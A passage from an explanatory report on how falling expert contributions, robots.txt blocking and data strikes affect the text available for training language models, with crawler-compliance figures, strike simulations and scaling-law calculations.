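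They also estimated difficulty, using a program trained on 2,360 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They found a shift from easy to medium questions but no consistent change in hard ones. This result is milder than that of Han and colleagues, whose study ran two and a half years longer, during which chatbots became able to answer many of the harder questions too.

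The LeetCode method also has problems. Interview exercises are self-contained puzzles, while many Stack Overflow questions are about software that won't install or two tools that won't work together. The program scored very well when Helic and Santos tested it on other LeetCode examples, but each exercise appeared in their data once in each of four programming languages. If they divided the examples at random, most of the test exercises would also have been in the training data in another language.

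Readers' votes don't show an improvement. Average scores fell by about 50% for questions and 40% for answers over the two years, but Helic and Santos found that the decline began before ChatGPT and did not speed up afterwards. Newer posts also had less time to collect votes. The vote counts by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues avoid that problem and don't show an improvement either.

Most of this research concerns questions, but a hard question adds expert knowledge to a training corpus only if someone answers it well. People who regularly answered questions were writing fewer answers, so Stack Overflow could gain less expert knowledge over time even as the share of hard questions grew. Longer answers are weak evidence against this, because length doesn't show whether an answer is right.

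### How the average can rise while expert material shrinks

Suppose experts write 200 answers a week on a site and other people write 800. Some people in both groups then stop, leaving 120 expert answers and 280 others a week. Suppose also that 90% of expert answers and 60% of the others are correct, both before and after people leave.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers | 200 | 120 | −40% |
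| Ordinary answers | 800 | 280 | −65% |
| Expert share of answers | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Average accuracy | 66% | 69% | +3 points |
| Correct answers | 660 | 276 | −58% |

The expert share and the average accuracy both improve, although experts write 40% fewer answers and nobody's work has got better. If s is the expert share at the start, e the proportion of expert answers lost and o the proportion of ordinary answers lost, the new expert share is

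s(1 − e) / [s(1 − e) + (1 − s)(1 − o)]

This is higher than s whenever e is smaller than o. A rising expert share therefore shows only that the number of ordinary answers fell faster than the number of expert ones.

Coverage of rare subjects can get worse even when the average quality of the text rises. If a little-used programming library attracts one expert answer a month on average, and the answers arrive at random, about 37% of months will pass without one. If expert answers fall by 40%, that share rises to 55%. An AI developer who wants a fixed amount of good text may benefit from the higher average quality, but one who needs a sound answer about every new piece of software will have more gaps to fill.

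### What robots.txt does

Good answers also have to be on sites that allow crawlers. A site's robots.txt file can set separate rules for named crawlers and for all others. If a site has no such file, crawlers may read everything on it.

Large AI companies use separately named crawlers for different jobs, as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT to read it. A site owner can therefore refuse training but still appear in AI search results. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, keeps a site's new pages out of the many corpora that developers build from Common Crawl's copies.

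The official 2022 standard for robots.txt includes a warning that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Site owners who want to enforce their rules need a stronger measure, such as a login page or a firewall that blocks crawlers.

Site owners set these rules and can also make exceptions for AI companies that pay them. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde blocked other AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's, which they attribute to licensing deals. The rules on these sites reflect the publisher's commercial decision, not necessarily its journalists' views on AI training.

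### The audit of 2024

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of how these rules had changed over time. It covered about 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, to follow each site's rules from January 2016 to April 2024.

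A site's tokens counted as restricted if its robots.txt file completely blocked at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Restricted share of tokens | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sources | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Most of the new restrictions came soon after OpenAI and Google published the names of their crawlers, which allowed site owners to block them. The largest sources increased their restrictions the most. They included many more news sites, forums and encyclopedias than the random sample, and were far more likely to earn money from advertisements or subscriptions.

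The totals overstate the loss to most individual developers, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one of them. Among the largest sources in C4, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI. The figure was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Some owners may have objected to OpenAI in particular, but others probably didn't know the names of the other companies' crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic said it did not use, but did not block its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

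Existing copies of the three corpora still contain these tokens. The audit shows how much of the old text a developer could not collect again without ignoring a site's rules, and which sites would contribute nothing new.

### Conflicts with terms of service

Many sites also restrict crawling in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues estimated that such terms covered 45% of the tokens in C4 by April 2024, about nine times the share that robots.txt restricted. Sites' terms and robots.txt files were often inconsistent. Some owners prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file, while others blocked crawlers in robots.txt but had no terms.

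Part of the disagreement arises because robots.txt can't express what many owners want. A site's terms can allow universities to use the text but not companies, or forbid anyone from using it to build a competing product. A robots.txt rule names a crawler but has no standard way to specify what the crawler's operator may do with the page. An owner who wants to allow research but not commercial AI must either admit Common Crawl, which supplies both, or block it for both.

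Crawlers rarely take account of terms of service, although a site owner might be able to enforce them in court. The share of the web closed to training could therefore be about 5% if one counts only the instructions that crawlers read, or nearly half if one counts everything owners have forbidden.

### Blocking in 2025 and 2026

The audit's figures are more than two years old. Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Later surveys can't test that forecast because they count websites instead of tokens, but they show that blocking remained common.

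| Sites examined | Date | What the researchers counted | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited | September 2025 | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited | September 2025 | Full block on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Sample of top landing pages | 2026 | Any AI crawler blocked by name | 12.7% |
| Startups selling to businesses | October 2026 | Any AI training crawler blocked | 3.2% |

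Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million sites that Chrome users visited most. In 2025, 9.1% of these sites blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl. About 4% blocked Google's search crawler, so most of the sites that blocked AI crawlers still allowed Google to crawl them for search.

The landing-page survey, *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), covered 11,100 landing pages and comes from Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services. Besides the 12.7% that blocked an AI crawler by name, Zyte reports that 27.2% blocked all bots with a general rule, and concludes that nearly four in ten sites effectively block AI. The 27.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the 4% that blocked Google's search crawler a year earlier, unless many sites with a general rule exempt search engines or Zyte counted partial blocks. The figure for named crawlers is easier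 to interpret, and it doesn't suggest a surge since 2025.

Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled startups backed by the investor Y Combinator and could read the crawler rules on 569 of their websites. Only 18 blocked an AI training crawler, and 467 mentioned no AI crawler. Startups want people to find them, and a chatbot trained on text about a product may recommend it. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed most of their method in advance and released the data.

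Surveys of robots.txt can also miss blocks, because a site's server can refuse or redirect AI bots that its robots.txt allows. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported a 336% increase over a year in the number of sites doing this. TollBit charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, so its customers are more likely than most site owners to block bots this way.

### Which kinds of text close

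News outlets with high ratings for factual reporting are the most likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 3,668 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating website, had graded for accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets blocked it far more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning (4.1%) ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) similarly shows that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

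These differences may already have affected training data. In FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from an already small 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the fall. Outlets may also have put up paywalls or published less than other sites.

News is only partly expert material, and specialist sites seem to have blocked AI crawlers less often than news sites. Among the million most visited sites, 9.0% of those on education and science blocked GPTBot, slightly below the overall rate of 10.6%. In the startup sample, only 3 of 168 makers of developer tools blocked a training crawler. Mehri and colleagues did not check the separate rules that many companies set for their documentation pages, which probably contain most of the technical detail. However, a company has little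 reason to block crawlers from the instructions for its own product.

Large educational sites are more of a concern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti randomly sampled FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a program selected for educational value. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had blocked Common Crawl from reading by August 2025. Only about a tenth of popular sites blocked Common Crawl, so those sites must have supplied a disproportionately large share of the educational text.

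Yet the researchers found no decline in the educational quality of newer text. The share of FineWeb that scored high enough for the educational selection rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Other sites may have filled the gap, or the score may be too crude to show the loss, because it measures how much a page resembles teaching material, not whether the page is accurate or adds anything new. The share could also rise while the amount of educational text fell, just as the expert share rose in the example of the 1,000 answers. Measuring how much blocking harms the models themselves would require training models on data with and without the closed sites.

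### Whether crawlers obey

The best-known training crawlers mostly respect a complete ban. Researchers at Duke University tested this by trying four sets of crawler rules on a busy university website, each for two weeks (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*). The first set had almost no restrictions, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed most of them into only one section, and the last told most of them to stay out entirely.

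A crawler has to fetch robots.txt to detect a ban, so the researchers measured compliance with the full ban as the share of the crawler's requests that were for that file. A crawler that complied fully would request nothing else and score 100%.

| Crawler | Operator | Purpose | Compliance with full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 100% |
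| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | 3% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetching pages for users | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Search | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Search | 4% |

Average compliance across all types of bot fell from 62% for the waiting time to 31% for the single section and 26% for the full ban. GPTBot, by contrast, obeyed the full ban perfectly, but only 31% of its requests kept to the permitted section in the single-section test. Of the 47 bots in the full-ban test, 15 never checked the file.

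The test covered one website and could identify crawlers only by their declared names. An impostor using GPTBot's name would make OpenAI look worse than it is, and the test would miss a company that scraped under an ordinary browser's name. There is some evidence of such disguise. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, documented Perplexity using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared one, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stricter replacement for robots.txt.

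Newer figures come mainly from TollBit, which profits when publishers worry about scraping. It found that 13.26% of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and 30% of scrapes in the fourth quarter, as Digiday reported. In Europe, about 15% of the page-fetching agents it could identify reached forbidden pages in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). This last figure doesn't show a fall from the earlier ones, because it counts agents and covers only Europe.

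The European figure covers bots that fetch a page to answer someone's question, not training crawlers. Pages fetched this way need not enter a training corpus, but they can. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a site blocks GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User, its pages may end up in users' conversations, and a company that trains on conversations could then learn from them.

### When posting falls and sites close

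Falling contributions and blocked crawlers both reduce the supply of text. If people post P new answers of some kind, and a share b of them is on sites that block crawlers, a crawler that complies with the blocks can collect P × (1 − b).

In the earlier example, 120 expert and 280 ordinary answers remained. If blocked sites hold 25% of those expert answers but only 5% of the ordinary ones, crawlers can collect 90 expert answers and 266 ordinary ones. The number of expert answers would then be 55% lower than the original 200, but their share, about 25%, would still be higher than the original 20%.

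A developer could recover 30 of the 110 missing expert answers by paying the owners of the blocked sites for access, but experts never wrote the other 80.

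## How much must be withheld before a model gets worse?

A group has to withhold a large share of a training corpus to make a model much worse overall. By a standard formula for language models, losing a tenth of the data raises the part of the error that depends on data by about 3%, and losing half raises it by about 21%. A much smaller group could make a model much worse in one subject, but only if its members wrote much of the material on that subject and the corpus contains little else that would help the model learn it.

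Nobody has measured how a real strike affected a model. The evidence comes from simulations on fairly small systems and from formulas that researchers fitted to the results of training many language models.

### Strikes against a film recommender

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a recommender system, a program that predicts which films a person will like from their own and other people's ratings. They used two datasets from the film-rating service MovieLens, one with 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people and the other with 20 million ratings by about 138,000 people.

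For each simulated strike, the researchers picked users at random, deleted all their ratings and retrained the recommender on the rest. They tested 16 strike sizes, from 0.01% of users to 99%, and ran each 250 times on the smaller dataset and 40 times on the larger. The strikers kept using the service as guests, so the recommender had no data on their tastes and could only rank films for them by average rating. In a second set of simulations, which the researchers call boycotts, participants also stopped using the service.

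The researchers measured the damage with "surfaced hits". A hit is a film that a user gave at least four stars. For a user with n hits among the ratings held out for testing, the researchers counted how many of those hits were in the recommender's top n films for that user. Surfaced hits is the sum of these counts across all users, divided by the total number of hits available.

With all its data, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits on the smaller dataset. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%. That drop of 0.7 percentage points was about half the benefit of personalisation, which was only 1.4 points better than ranking films by average rating. A strike by 37.5% of users lowered the recommender's performance to the level of a method introduced in 1999. A boycott by 30% of users lowered the share of hits to 53.9%, mainly because users who leave count as having no hits.

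| Strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The strikers lost the whole benefit, because the recommender no longer had their ratings. If they were typical users, their loss accounts for about 30 of the 37 percentage points lost on the larger dataset. The strike barely affected everyone else, probably because many of the remaining users had similar tastes. On the larger dataset, it took a strike by 77% of users to hurt the others as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller one.

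### When a like-minded group strikes

Specialists have interests in common, so random strikes are a poor model of their protests. Vincent and colleagues therefore also simulated strikes by half the members of a particular group, such as horror fans, and measured the effect on the other half.

| Group, half of which strikes | Ratings held by the whole group | Change in hits for the group's other members | Change in hits for everyone outside it |
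|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 753,769 | −0.71% | −0.64% |
| Women | 246,440 | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| Horror fans | 48,464 | −0.24% | −0.03% |
| Under-18s | 27,211 | −0.27% | −0.03% |
| Heaviest 10% of raters | 381,407 | −0.76% | −0.45% |

Horror fans contributed about 5% of the ratings, and a strike by half of them did roughly seven times as much harm to other horror fans as to the rest of the users. The researchers expected such concentrated harm from strikes by groups whose tastes differ most from the average. The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation was moderate by one measure (0.55) but negligible by another that is less sensitive to extreme cases (0.18). In at least one group, artists, the members who didn't strike got slightly better recommendations.

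A strike by the heaviest raters did more damage than the number of ratings it removed would suggest. Users outside the strike lost 1.84 times as much as they would in a random strike that removed the same number of ratings. A strike by retired people did only about half the expected damage. Rating many films doesn't make someone an expert, but the result supports the idea that recruiting the right people can matter more than recruiting many.

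### Giving the data to a rival

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, compared strikes with conscious data contribution, in which people give their data to a competitor. They imagined a large company that starts with a full dataset and a small one that has only what the protesters give it. They then trained both companies' models on four tasks:

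- predicting film ratings, with 10 million ratings from 72,000 MovieLens users
- predicting which images people will save on Pinterest, with 1.5 million interactions from 55,000 users
- sorting photographs into ten classes, with 50,000 training images
- detecting abusive comments, with 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions

The last two datasets don't identify users, so the researchers sampled individual images and comments instead of people.

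They scored each campaign by how far it closed the gap between the companies, a measure they call data leverage power. When people give data to the small company, the score is

(small − baseline) / (large − baseline)

where "small" and "large" are the performance of each company's model and "baseline" is the performance of a model with very little data. When people only delete data from the large company, the score is

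(best − large) / (best − baseline)

where "best" is performance with the full dataset. Suppose that the baseline is 50% accuracy and the large company's model reaches 100%. If donated data bring the small company to 70%, the score is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the donors also delete their data from the large company and its accuracy drops to 90%, the score rises to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

| Task | Participation needed for a score of 0.5 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
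|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Photographs | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Deletion added little. Combining it with donation raised the score by at most 0.05 at 30% participation and at most 0.09 at 50%. Strikes alone had very little effect below 50% participation.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For abusive comments, a model with 1% of the data already scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so more data could add only about 0.1. The table's scores also apply only if each company serves just the people whose data it holds. When the researchers tested the two recommenders on everyone, the small company's performance rose only in proportion to the number of donors, because it could not personalise recommendations for people who had not donated data.

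Experts who post in public have nothing to donate to a rival, because the rival can already read an open Stack Overflow answer. Donation works only with material that the rival can't otherwise get, such as unpublished notes or private conversations with a chatbot. Where donation is possible, it avoids some of the harm of a strike. Vincent and Hecht prefer it for systems that benefit people, such as diagnostic models that help doctors, because deleting data from these could lead to missed diagnoses.

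### The learning curve

Strikes do little and donations do a lot because of the shape of the learning curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the curve for language models with a formula that includes both the size of the model and the amount of data. For a model of fixed size, it reduces to

L(D) = E + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain if the model had unlimited data. B and β are constants found by experiment. B sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and β sets how quickly that error shrinks as D grows.

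The second term, B/D^β, is the reducible error. If a strike removes a share r of the data, D becomes (1 − r)D and the reducible error becomes B/[(1 − r)D]^β. Dividing the new error by the old one cancels B and D and leaves

(1 − r)^−β

The proportional rise therefore depends only on the share removed and on β. The published value of β is 0.28. Removing 10% of the data multiplies the reducible error by 0.9^−0.28, or 1.03, a rise of 3%. Removing 50% raises it by 21% and removing 90% by 91%. This assumes that the lost data are a random sample and that the developer does nothing to make up for them.

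The same formula shows why a rival gains so much from donations. If a small company has 1% as much data as a large one and β is 0.28, its reducible error is 3.63 times the large company's. If donations bring that 1% up to 20%, the multiple falls to 1.57, which closes 78% of the gap. Deleting the same 20% from the large company's data would raise its reducible error by only 6%. The 78% is close to what Vincent and Hecht found, but the match is partly luck because their tasks and measures were different.

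### How reliable the exponent is

The published β of 0.28 is probably too low for the data it came from. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the original training runs from a chart, refitted the formula and got a β of 0.366. The original team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding 0.2849 down to 0.28 had also made the published formula fit worse, though the rounding barely changes the percentages here. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the same runs and got 0.367. When that study fitted a separate curve for each model size, β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.41.

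Other training runs give values above and below 0.3. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found 0.353 for the web corpus C4, after requiring data and model size to have the same exponent. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports 0.298 from 117 experiments on programming code. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to two sets of runs and got values between 0.24 and 0.36.

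| Fit | β | Rise in reducible error, 10% of data lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.28 | 3% | 21% | 91% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 4% | 29% | 132% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 4% | 28% | 125% |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.298 | 3% | 23% | 99% |
| Videau and colleagues, lowest | 0.24 | 3% | 18% | 74% |
| Videau and colleagues, highest | 0.36 | 4% | 28% | 129% |

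The choice of β matters little for a small strike but quite a lot for an enormous one. It matters less for the total error than the table suggests, because the formula with the higher exponent applies it to a smaller reducible error. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, the reducible error is about 7% of the total under the original formula and about 4% under the corrected one. Halving the data would raise the total error by 1.6% under the original formula and by 1.1% under the corrected one.

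Videau and colleagues also question the formula itself. It treats model size and data as independent, but they found that the two interact, so that a larger model gains more from each extra token. If so, a larger model also loses more when data go missing. Their alternative raises the combined size and data terms to a power k,

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

where N is the number of parameters, and A and α do for model size what B and β do for data. The original formula is the case where k equals 1. Their two main sets of runs gave a k of 0.41 and 0.31, and the new version predicted the results of unusually large or data-starved runs more accurately. For a model so large that only data limit it, halving the data would raise the reducible error by 12–14%. That is a smaller percentage than in the table, but of a larger quantity, because their formula also puts the irreducible error E lower.

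None of these fits comes from the largest current models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the original formula's predictions got worse the further it was extrapolated beyond the computing power used to fit it. The curve is still a reasonable guide to the rough size of an effect, and it rules out a model collapsing when it loses a few per cent of its data.

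### Half of one specialism

An average over all text can hide a large loss in one subject. Suppose a group of specialists wrote 0.1% of a corpus the size of Olmo's, or about 6 billion tokens, and that this is half of the corpus's text on their subject. If they could remove everything they wrote, the reducible error over the whole corpus would rise by about 0.03%, which no developer would notice.

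If the specialism has its own learning curve with the same β, the group has removed half of the data on that curve, and the reducible error within the specialism would rise by 21%, about 760 times the overall figure. With the exponent for code, 0.298, it would rise by 23%.

This depends on the assumption that other data teach the model little about the specialism. A text on general chemistry may help with a question about a rare catalyst, and documentation for one programming library may help with another. To allow for this, let t be the value of an ordinary token for learning the specialism, compared with a token about the specialism itself. The effective amount of data is then

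S + tR

where S is the number of tokens on the specialism and R is the number in the rest of the corpus.

| Value of an ordinary token (t) | Rise in the specialism's reducible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 0.001 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% |

Even if an ordinary token is worth only a hundredth of a specialist one, most of the damage disappears, because there are about 500 times as many ordinary tokens. The specialists' power therefore depends on knowledge that doesn't follow from anything else, such as an undocumented fault in one version of a program or the side effects of a seldom-used drug. General skills in the same field are much harder to withhold. The values of t here are only illustrative, and finding the real ones requires training language models with and without the specialist text.

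In a 2022 dissertation, Vincent made a similar argument about a hypothetical shop with 20 million product ratings, 1 million of them for electronics. If everyone who reviews electronics deleted their ratings, the shop could no longer personalise its electronics recommendations, however many book ratings it still had. The example assumes that all the electronics reviewers take part.

### Deleting old data or withholding new data

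All the strikes in both sets of simulations removed data that already existed. Vincent and colleagues say their results apply less directly to people who stop contributing but can't delete anything, and they left strikes that unfold over time to later research.

The learning curve gives a rough estimate of how deleting old work compares with withholding new work. In this example, a corpus grows each year by 10% of its original size, and one group wrote 30% of the old material and would write 30% of the new. If the group deletes its old work and no copies survive, the reducible error rises by about 10% at once. If it only stops writing, the corpus after five years is 1.35 times its original size instead of 1.5 times, and the reducible error is 3% higher than it would have been without the strike.

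But the error is still about 8% lower than when the strike began, because everyone else kept writing. A developer would see a model that improved a little more slowly, and might not connect this with the strike. Strikers who can only stop writing would find it hard to prove they had any effect.

New subjects, such as software released after the strike starts, are an exception, because refusing to write about them has the same effect as deletion.

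### From film ratings to language models

The recommender results do not transfer directly to language models. Much of the damage to the recommenders came from strikers losing their own personalised recommendations. A chatbot doesn't need a programmer's old forum posts to answer that programmer's questions, so deleting them has no comparable effect. The damage to other users is the relevant figure, and it was only 4.2% on the larger dataset after a 30% strike. That dataset, with 20 million film ratings, is also tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train language models.

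Text and ratings also differ in how easily other data can replace them. A rating records one person's taste, which nobody else can supply, whereas many people can explain the same fact about a programming language. But a recommender can predict a missing preference from people with similar tastes, while a language model may be unable to infer a fact that is missing from its training data. Text could therefore be easier to replace than ratings on common subjects and harder on rare ones.

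The simulations also assume that the company retrains its model without the strikers' data. A company that keeps the old model keeps the benefit of the deleted data, a problem Vincent and Hecht call "data laundering". They chose models they could afford to retrain 70 times for each task. They wrote that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 might be too expensive ever to study this way, and suggested estimating the influence of particular data without full retraining. Other researchers have since trained smaller language models on corpora with whole categories of text removed. Those experiments provide more direct evidence about expert material.

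### Why strikes are hard to sustain

A strike large enough to matter has to attract many people who would benefit even if they didn't join. If a company responds by paying or crediting contributors, it will probably do so for everyone, including those who kept posting. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a paper on how groups can influence AI models through their data, lists this free-rider problem among the classic obstacles to collective action.

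The learning curve makes the problem worse. With β at 0.28, losing the first 10% of the data raises the reducible error by 3 percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% lost raises it by 34. Early strikers therefore make a sacrifice that has almost no effect, and they have to trust that many others will follow. Even in a group of 1,000 specialists who together hold half the material on a subject, one person dropping out of the strike reduces the damage by only about 0.03 percentage points.

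Strikers also lose benefits that other people keep. Those in the film simulations lost their personalised recommendations, and experts who stop answering questions lose recognition. Vincent and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to join a strike that mainly hurts others like themselves. Horror fans would spoil the service for other horror fans, just as programmers who withhold answers deprive other programmers.

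Copies of old work stay in use, and someone else may supply the same facts. Suppose that 30% of all contributors, chosen at random, delete everything they wrote. An answer that only one person had posted has a 30% chance of disappearing. The chance falls to 2.7% if three people had posted it independently, and to 0.2% if five had. Answers that only one person has posted are the most vulnerable, but a striker may not know which of their answers those are.

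The 30% strike in these simulations has a basis in survey data. Surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28–35% of consumers had boycotted a product or deliberately bought one for political reasons. In another survey, which Vincent and Hecht cite, 30% of American respondents had stopped using a technology company's products, or changed how they used them, in protest. But someone who has taken part in a boycott won't necessarily join any particular one. Only a few hundred people took part in the Stack Overflow deletions of May 2024, by the company's estimate.

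Small groups of experts may find it easier to organise. *Sync or Sink* (2025), which studies groups that alter their data to influence a model, cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that smaller and more uniform groups are better at overcoming barriers to collective action. It also warns that poor coordination can weaken a campaign. Twenty specialists who know one another can agree on what to withhold and notice if someone keeps contributing it, which thousands of anonymous forum users can't do.

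Companies hold much more detailed data than outside researchers, so they could simulate a strike in advance and prepare for it. Vincent and colleagues worry that a company could use the same method to rank groups by how useful their data are and ignore the interests of the groups whose data matter least.

### Strikes against current models

In March 2026 Vincent reconsidered the idea for current AI systems in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, accepting that larger training sets have made it harder than ever to damage a model's general abilities. In Vincent's example, one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% when the dataset covers ten people, but might add only 0.001 percentage points when it covers ten million. The numbers are invented, but they fit the shape of the learning curve.

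The guide makes a more hopeful argument about scarce data. As companies apply general models to more kinds of work, they need data from more fields with only a few true experts. Vincent thinks withholding or redirecting this data is promising, and that withholding evaluation data could give experts even more power, especially in the short term.

Evaluation data are the questions, answers and expert judgements that developers use to check how well a model performs. A developer may need only a few hundred good test questions in a specialism, compared with billions of tokens for training, so a few people could supply most of them. Without these people, the developer might still improve the model but could not tell whether its answers were right. More data from elsewhere would not help if nobody else could judge the answers.

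Vincent offers no experiment to support this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Experts who write and grade tests are often paid, so a strike would cost them income. The company could offer more money, look for experts in other countries, or keep using old tests for a while. In fields such as programming and mathematics, a computer can check many answers without an expert. The argument is stronger for subjects such as rare diseases, where checking an answer takes judgement and few people are qualified to do it.

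Unlike deleting forum posts, refusing to grade a model's answers lets an expert continue helping people in public. This avoids the main harm of a strike on a shared resource, but it leaves the expert's public answers available for training.

Vincent also argues that it has become easier for individuals to take part. Chat histories are mostly text, so people can export them and move to a competitor, and many tools work with several companies' models. The guide suggests opting out of training by default, switching products occasionally, and considering publishing less on the open web, or under more restrictive licences, until the rules on scraping are clearer. Opting out is free, and it matters for experts who now use a chatbot instead of a public forum, because their questions and corrections go to a single company that may be able to train on them.

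Companies will respond by relying more on licensed, private and AI-generated data. Vincent expects that experts will still have power, but that it will depend more on scarce data. That will be true only where companies can't buy or generate an adequate substitute for that data.

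## Do models lose more in expert domains?

Models probably lose more in expert domains, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from medicine. When researchers took a training corpus and removed every website that had blocked AI crawlers, a model trained on the rest did as well on general tests as one trained on the full corpus. Adding the blocked medical sites back raised scores on medical questions by about two points. Experiments that removed other kinds of expert text had mixed results, and most used models far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots.

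### Training without the sites that opted out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained only on sites that permit crawling. They started with the educational web corpus FineWeb-Edu and removed pages from every site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, blocked all crawlers or any of 11 AI crawlers.

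They also removed copies that Common Crawl had made before a site imposed its block. Most developers have no obligation to remove these older copies, but some do so. The Swiss team behind the open model described in *Apertus* (2025) removed sites that had imposed blocks from crawls going back to 2013, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps this rule. For these developers, a block imposed today removes a site's old pages from the training data as well as its new ones.

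The removal reduced the corpus's tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most pages dealt mainly with news, science and technology, and health. The overall mix of subjects hardly changed, although the shares of news articles and science and technology content fell slightly and the share of personal blogs rose.

Fan and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of the corpus, using 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. The compliant model's lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the compliant model falls slightly behind, at 41.1% to 41.4%, but the gap is still close to zero.

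Some of these tests were too hard for the models to be very informative, because the effect of removing text about a subject can't be measured in a model that never learned it. Both models scored about 20% on a common-sense test with five options per question, the same as guessing. Both scored 32.0% on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives 25%.

The compliant model did noticeably worse on questions about facts that appear in tables, lists and databases, and on factual questions that use statements altered to mislead a model. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical pages contain many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims, but they did not test either explanation.

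### Why copies soften the loss

Facts published on one site often appear on others. To test how far this protects a model, Fan and colleagues simulated every news publisher opting out. They removed 1,158 news sites from the compliant corpus, about another 4% of its tokens, and trained a third model on the rest. It averaged 42.6% on the general tests. It did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where news sites should have helped most.

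The researchers think other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts. To check for copies, they counted the pages that shared 50 consecutive words with pages from three of the blocked sites.

| Site | Matching pages, full corpus | Matching pages, compliant corpus | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| Medical Xpress, a health news site | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
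| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

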